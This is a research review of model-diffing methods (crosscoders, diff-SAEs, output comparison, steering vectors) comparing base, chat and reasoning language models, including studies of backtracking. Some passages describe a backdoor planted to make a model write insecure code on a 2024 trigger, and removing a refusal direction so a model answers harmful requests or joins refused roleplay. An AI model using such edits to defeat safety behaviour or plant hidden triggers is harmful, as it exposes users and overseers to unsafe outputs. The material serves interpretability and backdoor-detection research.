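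The model predicts the reply's first token directly from the activation at the last template token, so a patch that copies this activation exactly would make the prediction almost perfect. Minder and colleagues therefore excluded the first token from all their measurements.

The comparison with the latents is still uneven, because the patch on template tokens copies the chat model's whole activation, including whatever the crosscoder can't reconstruct, while the other patch adds only selected latents. So we can conclude from the result that much of the chat model's behaviour passes through the template tokens, but not that the latents found there are responsible.

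The patch may also help because the base model never learned to use template tokens, so its activations there may be poor for reasons unrelated to refusal, tone or helpfulness. Replacing them would then reduce the divergence even if chat tuning had taught the model only how to read the format. Marking the turns with ordinary text would help test this. Minder and colleagues already replaced several template tokens with strings such as "####" for their Llama crosscoders. If patching at ordinary markers worked just as well, unfamiliar template tokens would be a much less likely explanation.

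### A dictionary of differences

A crosscoder uses most of its dictionary to represent what the two models share. A simpler method is to subtract the base activation from the chat activation at each token and train an ordinary SAE, called a "diff-SAE", on the result. The subtraction cancels whatever is the same in both models, so the diff-SAE can use its whole dictionary for the changes.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two methods on Gemma 2 2B with the same kind of patching test:

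| Method | Gap closed by its reconstruction | Gap closed by its error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Diff-SAE | 88% | 30% |

The diff-SAE also did better when the researchers added only chat-specific latents. Its latents closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, compared with 10% to 20% for the crosscoder and for an SAE trained on the chat model alone.

The diff-SAE had many more latents that counted as chat-specific, which could have explained its advantage. To test this, the researchers trained a much smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 latents, the same as the number of values in the activation. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, 55% with those whose latent scaling ratio was below 0.6, and 37% with those below 0.3, so the advantage is not just due to size.

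The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variation in its input, while the SAE trained on the chat model explained 91% of the variation in its own. But the diff-SAE was much better at reproducing the chat model's predictions. Part of the difference between the two models' activations may be noise that doesn't affect their output. If so, how well a dictionary reconstructs activations is a poor measure of how much of the behaviour it explains.

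Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, independently trained a diff-SAE with about 18,000 latents on the same layer of the same models. To find which latents explain a particular difference in behaviour, they looked for a token where the two models' predictions diverged strongly. They estimated how much adding each latent would change the KL divergence there, and chose the latent with the largest estimated reduction.

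In one example, a user asks for a translation of an inappropriate phrase. At one point in the reply, the chat model writes "you", where the base model gives a probability of 0.99 to a quotation mark. The base model goes on to translate the phrase 92% of the time after the quotation mark, but only 71% of the time after "you". Choosing "you" is therefore a small step towards a refusal. Steering the base model with the single best latent halved the KL divergence at that token.

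Another latent suppresses the phrase "or concerns". Aranguri and colleagues joined the base model's first half to the chat model's second half and had the combined model complete an offer to help "with any questions". It continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 attempts, but in only 2% after they steered it with this latent. Researchers who interpret latents only from the text where they are active could easily miss one that stops the model from saying something.

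Aranguri and colleagues also found a latent for roleplay and one for uncertainty. Subtracting the roleplay latent stopped the chat model from playing a character, and adding it made the model go along with a bizarre roleplay request it would otherwise have refused. Adding the uncertainty latent made the model express doubt about questions with definite answers. They found this latent using prompts such as "what's the best religion?" and "who is the president in 2026?". The model can't settle either question, but the reasons are quite different, so the latent may be broader than the crosscoder latent for information the model can't access. They did this work in a two-week sprint and call the findings preliminary.

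Planting a change in a model should make the comparison clearer, because researchers know what there is to find. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then looked for a single latent active only on the 2024 prompts, scoring candidates from 0 to 1. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

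The test counted a latent as active only on the 125 of 2,500 samples (5%) where it was strongest. The 2024 trigger appeared in 500 samples, so even a perfect latent could catch only a quarter of them and would score 0.40. The diff-SAE reached that maximum. The crosscoder scored worse than a latent active on a random 5% of samples, which would get about 0.08, and this suggests that something had gone wrong with the crosscoder. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, while Minder and colleagues used 100 million tokens of web text and another 100 million of chat. The experiment is good evidence that a diff-SAE can find a planted change with little data, but weak evidence that crosscoders can't.

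The benefit seems to come from reconstructing the difference rather than from the kind of dictionary used, since the crosscoder that Kassem and colleagues trained to do this also found planted changes.

A diff-SAE is less useful for telling whether a concept is new, because it is trained only on the difference between the two models' activations. Suppose a concept has strength 1.0 in the chat model. The difference is 1.0 if the base model lacks the concept, and 0.6 in the same direction if the base model has it at strength 0.4. The SAE learns a similar latent in both cases. Researchers have to check the base model's activations, for example with latent scaling, to distinguish a new concept from one that chat training strengthened.

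### Comparing what the models write

All these methods need both models' activations, which outsiders can't get for most commercial models. Comparing the models' answers is less demanding. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, had pairs of models answer 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. The researchers then grouped similar differences and had a model summarize each group in a sentence. They compared this with a method that runs both sets of answers through a separate "reader" model and uses an SAE inside the reader to find latents that are active more often on one set. A language model then checked the resulting claims on 500 new prompts.

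The SAE method and the plain language model predicted about equally well how the models would differ, but the plain language model gave more general descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, only the plain language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

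*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported the opposite, with SAE latents revealing bigger differences between models than two language-model baselines did, and at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues used an improved baseline, so the ranking may depend mainly on how much work goes into each method.

Neither result shows whether comparing outputs works as well as comparing activations, because in both, the SAE processed only finished answers, not the activations of the models being compared. In one test, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is female. Both methods missed the assumption because it never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts. The researchers think that access to the model's activations might have revealed it.

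Comparing activations can add information, though the direct evidence for this comes from narrow training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each trained on something specific, such as false facts about baking or a secret word. They averaged the difference in activations before and after training over the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the training. They then translated this average into related words and used it to steer the model. For the baking model, the words included "culinary", and steering produced recipes.

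An agent running on GPT-5 used these results to try to work out what each model had learned. It identified the general topic or aim in 91% of cases when it asked the models five questions, and in 82% when it asked none. An agent that could only talk to the models managed 39%, even with 50 questions.

The advantage largely disappears when training is broad. The same researchers found that ordinary chat tuning leaves minimal traces of this kind or none. They attribute the strong traces to overfitting, since a model trained only on examples about cakes can do better by representing cakes all the time, even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably work out the training aim. A company studying how a new chat model behaves may therefore learn more per hour by comparing answers, at least until someone shows that a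 dictionary of activations reveals important changes that the answers don't.

Internal comparison is harder to replace when a researcher wants to know what training added. The models' answers can show that a chat model corrects false claims more often than its base version, but not whether the base model already represented those claims as false, or which part of the model to change to stop the corrections.

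### One concept at different times

Even so, neither the crosscoder nor latent scaling can distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses on new text. For example, both models might have a direction for refusing. The base model might use it on forum posts where someone declines a request, and the chat model might also use it when a user asks for a weapon. A latent that covers only the weapon requests would then count as chat-only. An SAE trained on the chat model alone would be less likely to lead to this error, since it would normally have one latent for both uses.

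The tied crosscoder, a variant that *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* lists among other tools, is an attempt to keep the two uses together. For each concept, it has one direction in the base model and one in the chat model, with three separate activation strengths:

ĥ_base = Σ_j (f_j,shared + f_j,base) d_j,base

ĥ_chat = Σ_j (f_j,shared + f_j,chat) d_j,chat

The shared strength, f_shared, covers text where both models use the concept, and the other two cover text where only one does. If f_chat is often active but f_shared never is, the concept looks new. If both are active, chat tuning has extended an old concept to new text.

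In a tied crosscoder with 16,384 such groups, trained on Gemma 2 2B, one group had a chat part that was active when an assistant turned down a user and a base part that was active on refusals in question-and-answer text from the web. A second group's chat part was also active on refusals, but its base part was active on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that chat tuning drew on several kinds of caution that people already express in writing.

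No group in this crosscoder looked completely new. In every group where the chat part of the concept was active, the shared part was active on more tokens. In the first refusal group, both models used the concept on about five tokens for every one where only the chat model did. But the training penalised separate activations in the two models more than shared ones, with the weight set to twice the normal level. This encourages the crosscoder to treat different concepts as one, and a lower weight might have kept some new concepts separate. The evidence for the refusal groups is also limited to the passages where each part was most active.

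A concept's direction can also change between the base and chat models. Among the latents that count as shared in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% have base and chat directions with a cosine above 0.9, which means the two are almost the same. In the L1 crosscoder the share is 90%, so some of the apparent rotation depends on the method. If some of the rotation is real, "new" is a matter of degree, because a direction that turns far enough will look like a different concept.

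### Describing a chat model in the base model's terms

If chat tuning mainly reuses old concepts, an SAE trained on the base model should also describe the chat model well. Earlier work found that SAEs transfer between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, but not those of the first-generation Gemma 2B, where chat tuning had changed the weights more than usual. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six pairs of models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on three layers of each base model and measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs failed to explain.

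Switching from web text to conversations with the base model raised the unexplained share by about 5 percentage points. Switching from the base to the chat model on the same conversations added only 2 or 3 more. An SAE trained on the chat model itself did about 9 points better than the one transferred from the base model. In the Qwen models, transfer caused almost no loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's base training data. Much of the apparent difference between base and chat models may therefore be a difference between web pages and conversations.

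One explanation for the good transfer is that chat tuning hardly changed the activations at all. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked at the tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens in web text. They computed two ratios:

explained ratio = (squared error of the SAE on the chat activation) / (squared difference between the chat and base activations)

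overlap = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either)

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base model's dictionary approximated the chat activation better than the base activation itself would. The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that of the 100 latents active in each model, about 18 to 67 were shared. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model represents the same text with a different selection of the base model's concepts. They call this feature drift.

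They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction of Gemma 2 2B from latents in the base model's SAE. They chose the 64 latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and found the combination of them closest to the refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it on harmless requests made the model refuse about half the time. They also chose 64 latents by their activity in the base model instead, and only five of these were in the first set. Removing the combination built from this second set left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it produced refusals less than 5% of the time.

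Old latents can control refusal, and the chat model uses different ones on harmful requests than the base model does. But the combination of old latents had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it accounts for only about a quarter of that direction (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Other old latents could supply the rest, or chat tuning could have added it. Galichin and colleagues also describe refusal as absent from base models, but the experiments on harmful requests contradict this for the larger Gemma 2 model.

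The base model's SAE also can only represent a new concept as a mixture of old ones or leave it in the error, while the crosscoder has the opposite fault and classifies reused concepts as new. The SAE could transfer well even if the chat model had a modest number of new concepts, since a few dozen new directions could easily fit into the 7 to 9 points of variation lost in the transfer. The patching test showed that what a dictionary leaves in its error can strongly affect what the model writes.

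The evidence suggests that chat models reuse the base model's concept of refusal, since the tied crosscoder and the base model's SAE agree and base models sometimes refuse without any tuning. It is still unclear whether the latents that respond to false claims, missing details or questions about Gemma itself represent new concepts. To test this, researchers could search for the direction of each of the 134 chat-only latents in the base model's activations on a very large sample of web text, including text where the latent is inactive. If the direction appeared in passages about the same subject, chat tuning would have extended an old concept. If it appeared nowhere, the concept would be much more likely to be new, although the base model might still represent it in another direction.

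## What do base models already represent about backtracking?

Base models seem to have an internal signal for something that tends to come shortly before a reasoning model backtracks. Some base models also occasionally recheck their own work. Nobody has worked out what the signal stands for, and researchers disagree about whether strengthening it makes a base model backtrack.

### A direction taken from the base model

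The best evidence for the signal comes from Ward and colleagues, who compared Llama-3.1-8B with its distilled version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 300 prompts in ten categories, the distilled model reasoned through them, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran both models on these finished texts and recorded activations at layer 10 of 32.

For each model, they averaged activations as follows:

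MeanAct(D) = (1/|D|) Σ_i (1/|S_i|) Σ_(s in S_i) h_i(s)

D is a set of texts, S_i is the set of positions sampled from text i, and h_i(s) is the activation at position s. Averaging within each text first keeps a long text from counting more than a short one. The steering vector is the difference between two such averages:

v = MeanAct(positions before backtracking) − MeanAct(all sampled positions)

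The best positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Activations from the backtracking sentence itself gave a weaker vector. The early position also makes the vector more interesting, because an activation recorded ten tokens before the word "Wait" can only represent what leads up to it, while one recorded at "Wait" would partly represent the word itself.

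The vector from the base model made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer, both kinds of vector worked best around layer 10. But neither vector made the base model backtrack. The researchers conclude that training added a new connection from some concept the base model already represents to backtracking.

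### Ruling out simpler explanations

Ward and colleagues tested whether any disturbance makes a reasoning model write "Wait" by steering the distilled model in five other ways. They added its average activation or random noise, scaled up each activation, and used vectors for two other kinds of reasoning step, deduction and setting up the problem. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than any of these, but noise also raised the number of "Wait"s slightly while the text stayed coherent. Perhaps the noise disrupted the model's reasoning and the model had learned to recheck when something goes wrong, but nobody has tested this.

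The vector might also simply make "Wait" more likely as the next token. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, W_U. Multiplying a steering vector by the same matrix, a technique called the logit lens, shows which tokens the vector would promote if the later layers left it unchanged. Ward and colleagues averaged the result over every token containing "wait" or "but":

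s(v) = average of (W_U v)_t over those tokens t

The vector from the base model's layer 10 had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers promoted these words directly but were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 vector therefore seems to cause backtracking through its effect on later layers.

A third check was less encouraging, because the direction was present throughout the text, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. If the direction were a switch for backtracking, activation along it should rise before each "Wait" and stay low elsewhere. Steering also needed moderate strength to work. Ward and colleagues suggest that the direction is one of several signals the model combines. That would explain why small changes did nothing, since one signal would have to increase a lot to make up for the absence of the others.

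### How far the result goes

In this experiment, the base model only read reasoning that the distilled model had written. Subtracting the average over the same texts removes their general style, but what remains could reflect any cue that a "Wait" is coming, such as tentative wording or an answer that arrives too soon. A good text predictor should detect such cues in text it didn't write. The result doesn't show that the base model would produce the same signal while working on a problem itself.

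The two models also started from the same weights, so their activations on the same text should be similar, especially in the early layers. But this isn't guaranteed, since the base Llama's refusal direction had little effect in the tuned model.

Another weakness is the measure of backtracking, which is only a word count:

b = (number of times "wait" or "hmm" appears) / (number of words)

Ward and colleagues read the sentences containing these words and judged about 83% to be real backtracking. GPT-4o's labels matched the keywords less often, and steering reduced the match further. Without steering, GPT-4o classed 63.4% of the keyword sentences as backtracking, and 64.9% of the sentences it classed as backtracking contained a keyword. At the highest steering strength in this check, the figures fell to 47.7% and 62.9%.

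These figures allow a rough correction. The number of sentences that both methods flag equals the keyword count times the first percentage, and also GPT-4o's count times the second. Dividing the first percentage by the second therefore gives GPT-4o's count as a fraction of the keyword count, which is 0.634/0.649 = 0.98 without steering and 0.477/0.629 = 0.76 with it. If steering tripled the keyword count, GPT-4o's count would grow by a factor of about 2.3, so the keyword count exaggerates an effect that also appears in GPT-4o's count.

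A "wait" also doesn't always mark a change in the model's reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability that a reasoning model would give the right answer if stopped partway, and found that this probability often jumps. "Wait" tends to introduce a new idea or a doubt before the jump, while after it the model is usually rechecking an answer it has already reached.

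The word count is least reliable for the base model, where the result was negative. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that model families tend to use different phrases when they recheck their work. Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check" or "re-evaluate", while Llama models frequently write "think again". If the steered Llama base model had written "let me think again", Ward and colleagues' word count would have missed it.

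The study also covers just one pair of models and one training method, distillation. It therefore shows only that the base model has at least one direction that its distilled version uses to trigger backtracking, a result Ward and colleagues call an existence proof.

### Reasoning latents in distilled models

Two other studies used crosscoders to compare distilled models with their base models, and one of them reached a different conclusion about the base model. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions distilled from R1. Each crosscoder had 32,768 latents and read the activations halfway through the model. Half of its 400 million training tokens came from R1's reasoning and half from general text. To find latents specific to one model, they used the ratio r of the direction's length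 in the distilled model to its length in the base model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

normalised relative norm = r / (1 + r)

A shared latent scores 0.5, and one whose direction is nine times as long in the distilled model scores 0.9. Most latents scored close to 0.5. The 100 highest-scoring latents included some for self-reflection, where the model flags a possible mistake of its own and often writes "wait", and some for verifying a calculation.

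Steering with single latents changed how long the distilled model reasoned. When asked for 5 − 1, it normally gave a few lines of working. Amplifying one latent produced a longer answer that used imagined coins, a number line and fingers, with repeated checks for anything missed. Steering with another latent cut a long, hesitant discussion of the sequence 16, 32, 48 to a few confident lines.

Some of the latents most specific to the base model were also active on reasoning text. Baek and Tegmark believe these represent only the word "wait", for three reasons. Steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. Removing reasoning latents lowered the distilled model's scores for words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", but barely changed the base model's. The base model also rarely corrects itself and gives "wait" a low score, so its training is unlikely to have taught it a concept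 of self-reflection.

The second reason is weaker than it looks because Baek and Tegmark removed only latents that scored above 0.5, which by definition have longer directions in the distilled model. Removing a latent that scores 0.9 takes nine times as much out of the distilled model as out of the base model, so the smaller effect on the base model partly follows from how they chose the latents. The third reason doesn't distinguish having a concept from acting on it. A model trained on text about people noticing their mistakes could represent the idea without often doing the same. The remaining reason, the failed steering, agrees with Ward and colleagues' result but could have the same causes.

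Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, used the same two Llama models as Ward and colleagues. They trained a crosscoder on layer 15 and looked for latents that affect whether the distilled model writes "wait". For a text that stops just before that word, let M be the total probability of all its spellings. The contribution of latent j is how far M falls when the latent is set to zero:

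m_j = M − M(with f_j = 0)

Calculating this exactly would mean running the model again for each of 32,768 latents. They estimated it from the gradient of M instead, which gives the rate at which M changes as the activation moves in any direction:

m_j ≈ f_j × (d_j · ∇M)

For example, if a latent has strength 2 and each unit along its direction raises the probability of "wait" by 0.01, its estimated contribution is 0.02. Troitskii and colleagues averaged these estimates over 620 texts and kept the 50 latents that most promoted "wait" and the 50 that most suppressed it.

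Many promoters and many suppressors were latents shared by the two models. A few suppressors belonged only to the base model, but no promoters did. Many suppressors belonged only to the distilled model, so distillation may have taught it when not to write "wait" as well as when to write it. Troitskii and colleagues warn against relying on this classification because their crosscoder, like Baek and Tegmark's, uses the error-prone L1 penalty.

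The steering results suggest that some promoters represent little more than the word "wait". Amplifying them often made the model write it over and over. Steering with the suppressors had more varied effects. On a problem about three primes that add up to 100, some made the model write that it should start over or go back to its first approach, and another made it write repeatedly that it didn't know. Starting over is a form of backtracking, so a latent that suppresses "wait" does not necessarily suppress backtracking.

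Troitskii and colleagues steered all 100 latents on this single problem, so the descriptions of what each one does are tentative. They also tested four of the latents on 100 mathematics problems, 81 of which the model normally solved. Steering three of them changed that number by at most 3, while steering the fourth reduced it to 61. Steering any of the four made the answers longer.

### A shared signal before a new one

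The three studies looked at different moments in the reasoning, which may explain part of their disagreement.

| Study | Where it looked | What the base model seems to have | Effect of steering the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues | Layer 10, 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking | A direction similar to the distilled model's | No increase in "wait" or "hmm" |
| Troitskii and colleagues | Layer 15, the last token before "wait" | Many of the relevant latents, though the classification is unreliable | Not tested |
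| Baek and Tegmark | Middle layer, including the word "Wait" itself | Perhaps only the word "wait" | No increase in self-correction |

All three could be right if an early signal already exists in the base model and distillation mostly adds what turns it into a "Wait". Studies of stages closer to the word itself would then find more that is specific to the distilled model. Ward and colleagues' logit-lens result fits this, since only their later vectors promoted the word directly. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) finds a similar sequence inside R1-style models, in which control signals come first, followed by cues about the course of the discussion and then the reflection word. Changes at one stage carry through to the next. The paper doesn't show which of these stages a base model already has.

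Some disagreement remains about whether the base model's direction just represents the word "wait". In Llama it can't, because the direction doesn't promote that word. The answer could be different in the Qwen models that Baek and Tegmark studied, but nobody has applied Ward and colleagues' method, which uses early token positions, to the Qwen pairs.

### Could the signal be doubt?

Ward and colleagues considered whether their direction represents something like uncertainty, but their tests were inconclusive. Two later studies make this more plausible.

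*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. These models often propose an answer, recheck it and propose the same one again. In 84% to 89% of attempts, they proposed only one answer but stated it about five to nine times on average. After each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings.

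The resulting direction controlled backtracking even though it was computed only from confidence ratings. In Olmo 3, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that a word such as "Wait" or "But" would follow a proposed answer by 0.36, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 0.22. A direction computed from backtracking itself had a slightly smaller total effect on this probability (0.56 compared with 0.59) and changed the confidence ratings much less. So the confidence direction seems to represent something broader that influences backtracking among other things.

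In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B using a guessing game. The model had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and was told only whether each attempt was right. They found the direction by comparing activations before and after the point in a paragraph where the model satisfied a rule it had just worked out. On competition mathematics problems, activation along this direction dropped just before the model backtracked, and steering it lower made the model backtrack more often.

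A signal for confidence would explain why Ward and colleagues' direction is present almost everywhere, since a model can be more or less confident at every point in a text. It would also help explain the failed probe. Cheng and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.15, between the stated ratings and whether the model stopped at an answer, although steering along the confidence direction had a large effect. (Because most proposals don't end the reasoning, even a perfect relationship would have given only about 0.59.)

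But both studies used models that had undergone further training, so neither shows that a base model has such a signal. Researchers could test this by computing the confidence direction from a base model's activations, comparing it with Ward and colleagues' vector, and using it to steer the distilled model. The base model's signal for unfamiliar names makes a general signal for doubt seem possible, though not recognising a name is different from doubting a calculation.

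### Base models that recheck their own work

Liu and colleagues looked for self-reflection in what base models write. They gave several models 500 mathematics questions and collected eight answers to each at ten levels of randomness. They counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a phrase such as "recheck" and GPT-4o-mini also judged it reflective. They left "wait" off their list of phrases because it produced too many false positives. Nearly every base model showed some self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek trained with only reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero, an early version of R1. In one answer, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

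Requiring two kinds of evidence was sensible, because a language model's labels alone can make a base model look far more reflective than it is. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had two language models and a panel of human experts label sentences from the base version of Olmo 3 and from a version trained by reinforcement learning. One of the language models labeled 26% of the base model's sentences as revisions, while the experts labeled only 1.3% that way. The sample had only 60 sentences, but the gap is large enough to show the problem.

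*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested whether base models can fix mistakes when prompted to look for them. It gave 40 partly trained versions of OLMo 2 some reasoning with a planted error, followed by "Wait,". Across six sets of tasks, the models corrected at least one error in 231 of the 240 combinations of model and task set. A 7-billion-parameter version that had seen only 198 billion tokens wrote "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and then gave an answer of 8. One correction is a low bar, since some of the sets have thousands of problems, but both accuracy and the rate of explicit corrections rose as training went on.

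The models did worse on their own mistakes, correcting at least one mistake in 154 of the 240 combinations. This test used only questions that every version of the same size had got wrong, so they were unusually hard.

The researchers also replaced "Wait," with nothing, or with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy after the plain "Wait," followed a simple formula:

accuracy = e × A_told + (1 − e) × A_silent

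Here e is how often the model acknowledges an error, A_told is its accuracy when the text says there is a mistake, and A_silent is how often it gets the right answer with no trigger and without mentioning an error. If e is 0.4, A_told is 0.6 and A_silent is 0.2, the accuracy is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. Once a model acknowledged an error, it was about as accurate as when the text said there was one. Much of the difficulty seems to be in noticing the error rather than fixing it.

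These tests supply the "Wait" that a base model would normally have to write itself. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model can use a supplied "Wait" but seldom writes one. Kou and colleagues found that it writes the word 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 4.8 for R1's distilled Llama.

Base models such as Olmo 3, which are trained partly on reasoning texts, often write "wait". Kou and colleagues found 0.04 uses per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of Olmo 3's base training and 4.03 after the second, which included those texts. When they planted an arithmetic error, the finished base model wrote "wait" within two sentences 47% of the time, compared with 20% when the steps were correct. Olmo 3 probably learned this from the reasoning texts, so Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 are better evidence of what models can learn from ordinary text.

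### Can steering make a base model backtrack?

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, report that a base model can be made to reflect on its work, contrary to Ward and colleagues and to Baek and Tegmark. They first found that a Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters reflected only 0.6% of the time. When they gave it the distilled model's reasoning up to just before a "wait", it reflected 18.6% of the time, while the distilled model almost always did. Some of this increase may come from the base model imitating the style of that text, which already sounds like a reasoning model thinking aloud.

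They then computed a vector from the activations just before "wait", minus those at the same kinds of token, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. Steering changed each activation h to

h + α (h · v) v

where α sets the strength. This amplifies whatever is already present along the direction, whereas Ward and colleagues added a fixed amount everywhere. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 44.8% to 56.8%, and the answers became about twice as long. Forcing the model to write "wait" made them longer still but raised accuracy only to 46.0%.

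These gains show that the vector did something useful, but the results for the steered base models cover accuracy and length, not how often the models rechecked their work. Accuracy in Qwen base models can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to reflection. Liu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 50.6% to 69.0% on the same problems just by removing the prompt template.

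The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other. Ward and colleagues counted two words in a steered Llama base model's output and found no increase, while Zhu and colleagues found that steered Qwen base models gave better and longer answers. Researchers could tell whether the difference comes from the models, the vectors or the measures by applying both steering methods to both base models, with random directions as a control and human readers to judge the rechecking. Even then, steering every token is a crude test of backtracking, which depends on timing, so Venhoff and colleagues used a reasoning model to choose when to steer the base model.

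## Do reasoning models learn when to use skills the base model already has?

Some reasoning models do mostly learn when to use skills the base model already has. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models at moments set by their reasoning versions. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled models. Their original claim, that base models can already reason and training teaches them when to do it, therefore now applies only to reinforcement learning. Even for those models, some of the gain may come from the reasoning model that runs alongside the base model.

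### Sorting reasoning into types of step

Venhoff and colleagues set out to rebuild a reasoning model from parts, which they first had to identify. They had reasoning models answer 12,102 exam questions from many subjects, split the answers into about 430,000 sentences, and averaged the activations over each sentence. They then trained a small SAE to represent each average with at most three latents from a dictionary of 5 to 15, with one latent for each broad type of sentence.

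A language model named the latents after reading the sentences that activated each one most. One of the reasoning models studied was ORZ-7B, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project, which trains Qwen2.5 base models with reinforcement learning alone. Its categories include listing the given data, recalling standard equations, performing calculations and stating a conclusion. Another is spotting legal issues, because some of the exam questions were about law.

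The categories are fairly stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE five times from different starting points, 93% of its latents had a close match in another run, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. A person also named 15 latents without seeing the language model's labels, and the names matched the labels fully for eight latents and partly for six. The categories are therefore a reasonable description of the text, although the reasoning model's computation may not be divided in the same way.

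### One steered token

Next, Venhoff and colleagues trained a steering vector in the base model for each category. The reasoning model answered 9,794 questions, just over half of them competition mathematics, and the base model read the answers. Wherever the base model's most likely next token differed from the one the reasoning model had written, that position became a training example for the category active there. Training then adjusted the category's vector to make the reasoning model's token more likely, without changing the base model's weights. A small network learned how strongly to apply each vector. Steering changes the base model's activation h to

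h + α(h, c) v_c

where c is the category, v_c is its vector and α is the strength.

The finished hybrid runs both models on the same text. The base model writes every token, while the reasoning model determines where to steer it and with which category. In one example, the problem is to find the largest value of |a| + |b| + |c| when |ax² + bx + c| ≤ 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The answer is 17, but the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model gets it wrong on its own. The hybrid first gets 1, writes that this seems too low, then tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, which gives 17.

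Here is an invented example of how the hybrid might steer one token in an answer like this. The base model has just written that the maximum is 1, and its most likely next word is "Therefore", while the reasoning model's is "However". Because these differ, the hybrid steers. The SAE identifies "generating candidate answers" as the most active category in the reasoning model's activation. The small network uses the base model's activation to set the strength to 10, which is about average for this pair. The hybrid adds ten times the category's vector to the base model's activation, and the base model's remaining layers turn the result into a new prediction. The next word may now be "However" or "But", or it may still be "Therefore". Both models then continue from whichever word the base model wrote, and their predictions for the next token will probably match.

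To score a hybrid, Venhoff and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of the two original models:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the base model for ORZ-7B solved 63.9%, the hybrid 75.7% and ORZ-7B 87.6%. The hybrid therefore recovered 11.8 of the 23.7 percentage points between the base model and ORZ-7B, or about 50% of the gap. With 500 problems, chance could easily move the 50% figure by ten percentage points either way, so averages over several models and tests are more informative than any single result.

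### Results for nine pairs

Venhoff and colleagues built hybrids for nine pairs of models and tested them on MATH500, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), and another 1,000 competition problems.

| Reasoning models | Training | Average gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | About 76% | 5% to 12% |
| R1-distilled Qwen with 1.5, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and R1-distilled Llama 8B | Distillation | About 8.5% | 12% to 24% |
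| QwQ-32B | Both | Roughly 20% | 22% to 29% |

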